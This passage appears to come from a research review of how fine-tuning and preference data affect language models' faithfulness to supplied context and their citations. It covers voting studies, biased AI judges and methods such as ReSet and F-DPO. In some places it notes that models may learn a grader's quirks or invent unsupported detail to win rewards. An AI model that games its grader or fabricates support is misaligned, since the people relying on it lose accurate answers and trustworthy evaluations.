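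The proposed explanation concerns the order in which a model learns. Examples that require the context produce the largest errors at first, so they dominate the early updates and teach the model to read. Once those errors shrink, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples that memory can also answer, and the updates push the model back towards memory. To make this precise, let c be the answer in the context, a the conflicting answer in memory, and p_t the model's probabilities after t training steps. The relative preference for the context is

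M_t = p_t(c) / (p_t(c) + p_t(a))

Goyal and colleagues prove that the preference for the context rises and then falls (M₁ > M₀ and M₁ > M₂) in a one-layer model where only the weights that direct attention can change and the step size is suitable. The proof assumes that at least half the examples require the context, so even a majority of such examples does not prevent the fall. Large networks are much more complicated, and the filtering experiment is better evidence for them.

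An obvious fix is to add training examples whose documents contradict well-known facts. When Goyal and colleagues added 10% of such data to one instruction-tuning dataset, the model relied more on altered biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not on altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%.

Fine-tuning seems to suppress a model's use of context without destroying its ability to use it. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked eight open models to retrieve it. Most of the chat versions did worse than the pretrained versions. Removing the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, recovered most of the loss. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the key words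 with the template and 95.8% without it. The template also reduced the models' attention to the user's text, which contains the documents.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues tagged the training prompts whose answers drew heavily on the user's text, and added the same tag when the model later had to use a document. This preserved the model's use of context without hurting general instruction following. The method should suit retrieval software, which can add the tag whenever it supplies documents, better than open chat, where users only sometimes paste one in.

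### Mixing the data and selecting better answers

The simplest remedy for the conflict in the two-way experiment is to train on both kinds of data together. Wu and colleagues did this as a baseline, repeating examples from the smaller sets so that each set had equal weight. They then added a method called ReSet, which works as follows:

1. Start from the model trained on the mixed data and take a random subset of its training prompts.
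2. Generate several answers to each prompt, varying the settings that control how random the output is. One pass gives seven answers.
3. Score each answer as s_task + 2s. Here s_task measures performance on the task, and s is GPT-4's rating for an open-ended request or the faithfulness score for a grounded task.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, with 2,000 prompts from each of the four training sets.
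5. Fine-tune the model once more on these 8,000 answers, for a single pass and at a lower learning rate.

A variant, ReSet-S, generated twice as many answers, used ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 to rate instruction following, and kept only 2,000 answers in total.

| Training added to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, longer answers | Faithfulness, copied answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
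| Grounded data only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| ReSet answers only | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Mixed, then ReSet | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then ReSet-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(The 0.88 is the average of the three scores that Wu and colleagues report for separate data sets. Their own table gives 0.85 as the overall figure.)

Mixing did rather well, although Wu and colleagues describe it as far from ideal. Compared with training on grounded data alone, it recovered 0.26 of the 0.30 points lost in instruction following and scored 0.02 lower on faithfulness. Much of the damage in the two-way experiment therefore looks like forgetting, in which a model loses a skill it is no longer trained on. If the two goals were incompatible, the mixed model should have done clearly worse on at least one of them.

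ReSet mainly improved the faithfulness of longer answers. Part of that gain may not be real, because the method chose its training answers using the same kinds of scores later used to grade the model, as in the best-of-four test by Gao and colleagues. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by testing on data sets the model had not trained on, but they didn't use a new faithfulness scorer or human raters.

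The experiment shows a conflict between training objectives, not an effect of preference optimization, because all the losses came from supervised fine-tuning. ReSet is the part that most resembles preference optimization, since it trains on the answers that judges rate highest. It improved faithfulness, which was one of the qualities the judges scored.

### Whether the conflict persists in newer models

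LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B date from 2023. The conflict still appears in newer models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the data, and most of the newer studies test the conflict in only one direction.

There is fairly direct evidence that grounded training can hurt instruction following. *SelfAug* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on retrieval tasks substantially lowered scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, but did little harm to general knowledge. Its method limits how far the model's output probabilities can move during training, which kept the IFEval scores stable. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that training on questions about tables lowered Mistral models' IFEval scores by more than 20 points but raised those of models based on Phi. IFEval also measures rule compliance more directly than GPT-4's rating in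 the older experiment.

Short training answers may cause much of the loss in instruction following. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three models on factual answers that averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Across 60 trained versions, those whose answers shortened most also tended to lose most on IFEval (a rank correlation of 0.77). One model, asked for a lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, wrote a single sentence and ignored the lowercase rule. Grounded tasks often have short answers too, so developers could plausibly avoid some of the loss by writing longer grounded examples.

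*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three small models. When the prompt contained one short false statement, such as that Messi plays basketball, tuning reduced how often the models followed it, from 68% to 26% for Llama 3.2, from 65% to 22% for Qwen 2.5 and from 87% to 37% for Gemma 3. When the same false claim appeared in a longer, coherent passage, the tuned models still followed it in 88% to 99% of cases. Retrieved documents usually look more like the passage, so the loss in practice may be much smaller than it was with the short statements.

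Before and after tuning, the same parts of the network controlled whether the model answered from context or memory. Suppressing or amplifying them shifted the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models can still use context after fine-tuning. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that pretrained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models generally follow context that contradicts their memory at least as much as the tuned versions do. For the smallest Llama, though, which version followed context more depended on how the prompt expressed the claim.

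These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because companies usually also apply preference optimization to their instruction-tuned models. They also use false contexts, where rejecting the false claim makes a response more factual but less faithful to the context. They don't show whether instruction data still makes newer models add unsupported material when the context is true, which is closer to what happened to LLaMA-7B.

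*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports the reverse problem. Qwen3 models fine-tuned with relevant documents answered better when the documents supported the right answer, but worse when they had no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer. A model that follows a wrong document is still faithful to its context, so training for faithfulness can reduce factuality when retrieval returns wrong documents.

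The effect on grounding also depends on the content of the instructions. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) fine-tuned a model on instructions to adhere strictly to supplied claims, so following the instructions meant staying within the context. The model's grounding stayed strong, and adding DPO improved it more than supervised fine-tuning alone (see "Training that rewards following the supplied context").

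Telling a trained model to stay within its documents is less reliable. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gave 13 models complex instructions along with flawed search results. The best model met 83.8% of the requirements but met all of them in only 26.8% of tasks. Models often answered when their instructions required them to refuse for lack of evidence. The benchmark does not compare models before and after tuning, so it cannot show which stage of training caused these failures.

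## What human voters and AI judges reward in cited answers

Votes between cited answers can show whether people reward support or merely the presence of citations.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early study, suggested that people might even find well-supported answers less useful. The study put 1,450 queries to each of four services that answered searches with cited text (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had 34 paid annotators judge the answers. The annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on a five-point scale before checking its citations. Both ratings averaged about 4.5, but the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they belonged to.

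Bing Chat had the highest citation precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34), while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. The four services' averages alone give the same figure, so it amounts to a comparison of four products and cannot show which of two answers to the same question people would choose.

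The proposed explanation is that systems copy text from their sources, which keeps citations accurate even when the text does not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. Annotators had good reason to find that answer unhelpful, even if its citations were accurate.

Later studies use votes between two answers to the same question, which is also the form that preference pairs take.

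### How to read the coefficients

The studies below all fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model to votes. Two of them follow a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from unnamed models. The method adds features of the answers to the model:

P(A beats B) = σ(b_A − b_B + γz)

Here b_A and b_B are the general strengths of the two models that wrote the answers, and z is the difference between the answers on a feature such as the number of citations. For citation counts n_A and n_B, z starts as (n_A − n_B)/(n_A + n_B), so a lead of 6 citations to 4 gives 0.2 and a lead of 26 to 24 gives 0.04. LMSYS then normalises z so that different features can be compared. Normalising usually means making one unit equal to one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers in the data.

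The number γ is a *logistic coefficient*, so raising z by one unit multiplies the odds that A wins by exp(γ). With γ = 0.29, the odds rise by a factor of 1.34, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 57%, but a 90% chance to only 92%.

Because the change depends on the starting point, some researchers instead report an *average marginal effect*, which is the change in the probability of winning, in percentage points, averaged over all comparisons. Near even odds, dividing a small coefficient by four gives roughly the same figure, so a coefficient of 0.29 corresponds to about 7 points.

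Both numbers describe associations, and LMSYS warns that an unmeasured cause can affect both the feature and the vote. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression would attribute the preference for it to length.

### Public votes in Search Arena

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from the public on 13 models between March and May 2025. Users typed their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. Only about a fifth of the prompts were requests for a simple fact, and the rest were for things like recommendations, analysis or instructions.

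Users tended to prefer longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). The preference for length was less than half as strong when they wanted a simple fact. More citations had the largest effect on preference when users asked for analysis and no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance.

Long answers have room for more citations, so the preference for one could have been a side effect of the preference for the other. Arena, which runs the site, published an earlier analysis of about 7,000 of the votes. It included length, citation count and type of source in one regression, and only length and citation count remained significant.

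To test whether it mattered that cited pages supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues took about 780 conversations and downloaded the cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims with their citations and labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind in each answer to the regression. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. A typical lead in supporting citations would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7%.

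Both coefficients may be too high, because the description of this regression mentions no control for length, and longer answers make more claims and so have more citations of both kinds. But length would not explain why irrelevant citations did as well as supporting ones. A better explanation is that some "irrelevant" citations were hard for voters to spot, such as citations to pages on a related subject or citations for claims that went slightly beyond what the page stated.

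The votes were also noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are consistent with voters treating the number of citations as a quick sign of support. They do not suggest that voters dislike support, because the coefficient for supporting citations was not negative.

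### Researchers' votes in SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) used the same kind of voting for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The site also accepts votes from other researchers, after a check for anomalous voting. It had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026.

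Both models in a comparison received the same 30 passages from the literature. Software then removed formatting such as bold text from their answers and put all citations into one style, so voters saw fewer superficial differences than in Search Arena.

More citations barely helped here. Their coefficient was 0.039, which adds about one percentage point to the chance of winning at even odds, compared with a coefficient of 0.141 for length. For a random sample of 3,000 votes, OpenAI's o4-mini labelled whether each citation supported what the answer attributed to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, so a typical lead in them would raise the chance of winning from even odds to about 54%. Irrelevant or contradicting citations had a coefficient of −0.154, and a typical lead in those would lower it to about 46%.

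This is the best evidence here that human voters can reward citation support. The comparison with Search Arena is inexact because Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so contradictions could account for part of the negative coefficient.

The researchers also could have voted this way without opening the cited papers. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes comparing o3, the top-ranked model, with other strong models. They found that o3 explained the cited papers in more detail, used more precise terms and covered more of the subject. An expert could prefer such an answer just from reading it, and its citations would also tend to be sound.

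Voters' judgments were fairly consistent. In a check of 400 comparisons, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When voters judged the same answers again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

### More sources or more citations

An answer can have many citations because it draws on many papers or because it cites a few papers repeatedly. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the two. They analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter picked a winner. Their measure of *citation diversity* is the Shannon entropy of the citations:

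D = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has D = 2. If it cites each of them twice, the number of citations doubles but D is still 2. If it cites one paper five times and the other three once each, D falls to about 1.55, although there are still eight citations.

Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates an overall effect for each feature while allowing for differences between models, pairs of models, subjects and types of question. They also controlled for answer length, the average age of the cited papers and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, as measured by automatic text similarity.

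A one-standard-deviation rise in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same rise in citation count lowered that chance by 3.5 points (interval 1.8 to 5.3). Having more content that the other answer lacked raised it by 4.2 points. Length and the age of the papers had no significant effect.

The effect of citation count is negative, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient in overlapping data. The most likely reason is that their regression did not separate count from diversity. When diversity is held fixed, a higher count mostly means citing the same papers more often, and readers may find that cluttered or suspect padding.

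A second data set, ResearchQA, shows the same pattern but is much smaller, with 169 usable comparisons between answers from two models, judged by 31 PhD-level annotators. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and count lowered it by 6.5, though the interval for count almost reaches zero. Length raised it by 21.4 points, so researchers sometimes care about length. Mismatches between numbered citations and the reference list, which a reader can notice without opening any source, lowered it by 10.1 points for a one-standard-deviation increase.

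None of these features shows whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. A preference for many different sources could reflect careful reading or another shortcut.

### AI judges that could not open the sources

Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B. Only Skywork had been trained specifically to judge answers. The researchers prompted each model to choose the better answer based on relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The human voters could look at the cited sources, but the models received only the question and the two answers.

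This table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes on the SciArena data when a feature rises by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Feature | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| Citation count | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
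| Length | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |

All four judges favoured diversity about three to four times as strongly as the humans did. The judges differed much more on citation count. Skywork penalised it heavily, Llama penalised it slightly, and the other two showed no clear preference. Three of the judges strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork did not, perhaps because of its training as a judge. A sentence telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions, so a better prompt is unlikely to remove this preference.

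On ResearchQA, the judges did not penalise mismatched citations as the human annotators had. Hou and colleagues then tested this directly by altering the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving the text unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

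Every judge also penalised incorrect past years more than future years, although a future date is plainly impossible. Judges that carefully checked whether references were valid would be unlikely to do this. The researchers altered the answers at random, so the experiment is better evidence of causation than the regressions. The judges clearly respond to how a reference looks, and without search tools they have little chance of noticing a link to the wrong paper.

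Stronger models may also be poor substitutes for researchers as judges. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges on 2,000 SciArena pairs, and the best, o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1% of the time. The test did not include the newest models. Later sections cover judges that scored fine-tuned models ("How judges rewarded invented citations in answers on EU financial rules") and judges that received the context ("Reward models that check the answer against the context").

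### Why the results differ

| | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Public | Researchers | Researchers, from SciArena |
| Votes in the data | 12,652 | 20,832 | 12,249 |
| Sample labelled for support | About 780 conversations | 3,000 votes | None |
| Regression | Bradley–Terry with added features | Bradley–Terry with added features | Mixed-effects logistic |
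| Control for differences in content | No | No | Yes |
| More citations | +0.209 | +0.039 | −3.5 points |
| More supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 | Not measured |
| More irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) | Not measured |

Expertise is an obvious explanation for the difference between the public and the researchers. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides some experimental support for it. Li and Aral showed search answers to 4,927 US adults, randomly assigning who saw reference links and whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. Links increased trust in the answers, and broken or invented ones increased it as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. But having a degree is not the same as knowing the subject of the question, and the participants rated their trust in single answers instead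 of choosing between two.

Access to the sources helps explain the AI judges' results, but it affects people's judgments only if they check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though valid ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

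The participants checked the citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Checking meant hovering the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, so even this figure overstates how often they read a source. They trusted the answers they checked less, perhaps because doubt led them to check. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. If Search Arena's users looked at sources as rarely, that could explain why irrelevant citations did as well as supporting ones.

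The task probably matters too. In Search Arena, each model did its own search, so a long list of citations could mean that the model had searched more widely, which users could reasonably value. One Perplexity model, for example, won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use a lot of search material and 57.6% when set to use a medium amount. In SciArena, both models worked from the same passages, so extra citations could not reflect a better search. This difference could have made citation count matter less in SciArena even if the same people had voted on both sites.

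The choice of controls also changes what a coefficient means. If better-informed answers tend to have more citations, the citation coefficient in a regression that doesn't control for content will include some of the value of the information. Hou and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for how much the content of two answers differs, but that control doesn't measure whether the content is correct.

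No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. In a useful experiment, members of the public and researchers would vote on the same answers, with supporting citations replaced at random by irrelevant ones.

### The signal that training would receive

If a reward model learned the Search Arena pattern exactly, irrelevant citations would earn almost as much reward as supporting ones, and they are much easier to produce. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier railway calculation, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of an answer with a typical lead in irrelevant citations by exp(0.27/0.1), or about 15. The SciArena coefficient for irrelevant or contradicting citations would instead cut those odds to about a fifth of their original value. The same training method could therefore encourage or discourage bad citations, depending on whose votes trained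 the reward model.

Labels from AI judges could create different incentives. Skywork's votes would discourage repeated citations much more than researchers' votes do. Gemma's votes would mainly encourage longer answers with more content and more varied sources.

These calculations assume that the answers are otherwise equal and that training reaches its optimum, which it rarely does. A reward model might also fail to learn the difference between supporting and irrelevant citations, even if the votes reflect it. None of the three voting studies trained a model on its votes, so they show the signal that training would receive but can't establish how a trained model would behave.

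## Preference pairs that favour style over support

In the experiments in this section, several groups trained models on preference pairs and then measured the factuality or logical entailment of what the models wrote. The results show how a choice of pairs can teach a model to invent things. None of the experiments measured whether answers matched a supplied document, so they support the claim about grounding faithfulness only indirectly.

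### Chosen answers with facts the model does not know

Choosing the more accurate answer in every preference pair can backfire. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted Llama 2 7B to write more accurate biographies from memory. For each of 495 people, the model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. In a test on biographies of other people, adding the passages raised the model's FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, from 39.1% to 55.4%.

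Lin and colleagues then built two sets of pairs. In the first, the model wrote the chosen biography with passages and the rejected one without them. In the second, the model wrote both biographies from memory, and the one with the higher FActScore became the chosen answer. After training, each model wrote biographies of 183 new people without passages.

| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
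|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, chosen answer written with passages | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last model learned from the most accurate chosen answers but became by far the least accurate. Compared with a model trained by SFT on the same kind of biographies, it made about as many correct claims but nearly 50% more wrong ones. It seems to have learned to write the kind of detail a model with access to Wikipedia can provide, without having the facts.

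The same thing could happen to the railway assistant. Suppose an employee who knows that refunds take five working days includes that in the chosen answer, but the prompt contains only section 7, which gives no payment time. The model can learn only that answers with a payment time are preferred, and it may then make one up for the next customer.

Research on supervised fine-tuning suggests the same. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly and hallucinate more once they have learned them. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), hallucinations mimic the answers in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

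A competing explanation is that learning new facts damages a model's recall of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on other previously known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

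To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented facts about entities with either realistic names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, or random identifiers. Realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, but even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. The main cause therefore seems to be interference between similar facts. If the model had run out of storage, or had learned to answer whether or not it knew, the random identifiers should have caused forgetting too.

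Interference doesn't fully explain the errors in the biographies. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right, whereas the biography model kept most of its correct claims and added many wrong ones. That looks more like a tendency to add detail than forgetting. Both effects could occur in the same training run.

### Pairs that reward helpful answers

In a larger experiment, Lin and colleagues built preference pairs in a more typical way, without drawing on a model with better sources. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and had it write four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions. The model then rated its own answers for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and they paired the best and worst answers to each instruction.

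An AI judge preferred the answers of the model trained with DPO on these pairs to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time. The DPO model's biographies were 22% longer and contained more correct claims (24.6 instead of 21.1) but also more wrong ones (35.0 instead of 26.8), so the FActScore, which measures the share of correct claims, fell from 44.7 to 42.3. On two other sets of factual questions, the score rose by 3.0 points on one and fell by 1.5 on the other. The number of wrong claims rose on all three sets.

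Lin and colleagues then added 3,315 pairs ranked by a separate factuality checker. The checker compared each claim with retrieved passages, but the model had written both answers without retrieval, so the chosen answer was not based on more information than the rejected one. The researchers also dropped any pair whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale. The biography score recovered to 44.9, and the judge still slightly preferred this model to the one trained without the extra pairs (51.7%).

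Training on the factuality pairs alone gave a higher biography score of 47.1, but the judge preferred the resulting model only 40.8% of the time. Each kind of pair improved the quality it targeted and made the other somewhat worse. Mixing them largely avoided this trade-off, much as mixed data did for Wu and colleagues.

### Combining entailment with fluency

Another approach is to put both qualities into the score that ranks the answers. Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. They started with SFT on 13,211 explanations by students. The model then wrote three explanations for each of 500 questions, and two other models scored them:

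- The *entailment score*, S_NLI, is the probability that the explanation implies the text of the correct option, as estimated by a small natural language inference model.
- The *verifier score*, S_ver, comes from a language model trained to rate explanations from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Bao and colleagues use it to keep explanations clear and fluent.

They tried two ways of combining the scores:

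H_A = 0.5 S_NLI + 0.5 S_ver

H_M = (0.7 S_NLI · 0.3 S_ver − length penalty) · g

Here g is 0 if the explanation covers too little of the correct option and 1 otherwise. Two explanations became a pair if their combined scores differed by at least 0.05.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fluent but vague explanation has an entailment score of 0.05 and a rating of 4, which rescales to 0.75. A terse, logical one has an entailment score of 0.90 and a rating of 2, which rescales to 0.25. The verifier's rating alone would favour the fluent explanation. H_A favours the terse one, by 0.575 to 0.40. If both pass the coverage test, H_M also favours the terse one, by 0.047 to 0.008 before the small length penalty. But that gap is below 0.05, so the pair would probably not enter the training data. In practice, H_M kept two to four times fewer pairs than H_A.

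This kind of entailment measures whether an explanation implies the correct option. It does not measure grounding faithfulness, which in ALCE means that a source supports the answer. An explanation could score well by stating the right answer and inventing the reasons.

The table gives results on one of the biology sets. A dash means Bao and colleagues give no figure, and ranges cover results from different training sets.

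| How the pairs were ranked | LLaMA 2 13B, entailment | LLaMA 2 13B, verifier rating | Qwen3 8B, entailment | Qwen3 8B, verifier rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (SFT only) | 0.056 | 3.20 | 0.196 | 2.50 |
| Verifier only | 0.291–0.297 | 3.05–3.06 | 0.137 | – |
| Entailment only | – | – | 0.142 | – |
| H_A (sum) | 0.321–0.369 | 3.07 | 0.139–0.141 | – |
| H_M (product) | 0.386 | – | 0.182–0.186 | 3.09 |

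Bao and colleagues argue that neither score works alone, because ranking by fluency should reward wordy answers and ranking by entailment should produce short, repetitive ones. The results only partly support this. For LLaMA 2, pairs ranked by the verifier alone raised entailment about fivefold, so most of the improvement came without any entailment signal. These pairs also slightly lowered the verifier's own rating. For Qwen3, every kind of pair left entailment below the SFT model's level, including pairs ranked by entailment. Ranking by the product of the two scores reduced entailment the least, while ranking by their sum did no better than ranking by entailment alone.

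The combined scores raised entailment on all five question sets for LLaMA 2, on four for Gemma 4 and on two for Qwen3. The same small model ranked the training pairs and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from the trained models learning its quirks, a risk Bao and colleagues acknowledge.

Bao and colleagues have more direct evidence about AI judges. They had GPT-4o-mini compare 100 explanations by the LLaMA 2 SFT model with 100 by a version trained on verifier-ranked pairs. It preferred the SFT model's explanations 69 times, although they were much less likely to imply the correct answer. In a larger sample, 44% to 69% of the SFT model's explanations, depending on the subject, also contained web addresses, which the researchers count as hallucinated.

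Bao and colleagues blame a preference for long answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. But nobody varied length separately in the comparison of explanations, so other differences could have mattered. The same judge also preferred GPT-4o-mini's explanations to those of the trained Qwen3 model in 95 of 100 cases. That could be because of their length, because the judge favours its own writing, or because the explanations were better.

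### Flipping the misordered pairs

If the labels cause the harm, correcting them should repair it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called F-DPO. In their example, a rater might prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the plain answer "Canberra".

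The original pairs came from Skywork, a public preference collection labelled by people and AI judges. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer h = 0 if it was factual and h = 1 if it contained any error or unverifiable claim. More pairs with a clear difference came from prompting a model to add two or three errors to a correct answer while keeping it fluent and confident. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

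F-DPO changes ordinary DPO in two ways. One is *label flipping*, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers when the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Let Δh = h⁻ − h⁺, the rejected answer's label minus the chosen answer's, so that pairs with Δh = −1 are swapped. After flipping, Δh is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual and 0 when both answers have the same label.

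The other change is a margin λ in the loss:

L = −log σ(β(m − λΔh))

As in the DPO loss given earlier, m is log(π_θ/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one.

L is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair when Δh = 0. When Δh = 1, the model must raise the factual answer's odds much further before the loss becomes small. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 in their main experiments.

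The Australian pair shows the effect of each change. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so m = 0. Training pushes on m with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope, βσ(−β(m − λΔh)). The table assumes β = 0.1.

| Version of the pair | β(m − λΔh) | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no margin | 0 | 0.69 | 0.05 towards Sydney |
| Flipped, no margin | 0 | 0.69 | 0.05 towards Canberra |
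| Flipped, with margin | −10 | 10.00 | 0.10 towards Canberra |
| Original labels, with margin | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 towards Sydney |

Flipping the pair reverses the push without changing its strength. Adding the margin doubles the push at first and makes a larger difference later. Once m has reached 20, the push under ordinary DPO has dropped to about 0.012 because the loss on the pair is already low, while with the margin it is still almost exactly 0.10.

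The last row is less obvious. Applying the formula to an unflipped pair gives Δh = −1, which reverses the sign of the margin, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The margin may have done well even without flipping because it stopped the harmful pairs from having much influence.

### What the repaired pairs changed

Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models on held-out questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality and, separately, for helpfulness. The hallucination rate is the share of answers with a factuality score below 5.

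| Model | Hallucination rate: start | DPO | F-DPO | Helpfulness: start | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 7.90 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 4.76 | 5.92 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 7.21 | 7.33 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 5.57 | 6.36 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.51 | 5.02 | 6.01 |
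| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 7.30 | 7.34 | 7.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 6.79 | 6.98 | 7.23 |

Ordinary DPO made all seven models more helpful but increased hallucination in five of them, though the smallest increases could be due to chance. Models trained with F-DPO hallucinated less than those trained with ordinary DPO in every case and were also more helpful. However, Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training.

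The best evidence that the labels were at fault comes from a test on five of the models, in which Chaduvula and colleagues flipped the order of some preference pairs but left out the margin, so the loss was the same as in ordinary DPO. All five models hallucinated less than with ordinary DPO. Qwen2 7B's rate, for example, was 17.6% instead of 23.8%. Four models ended up below their starting rate, and Llama 3 8B finished at 26.0%, close to its starting 25.8%. Adding the margin reduced the rate further in all but Gemma 2 9B.

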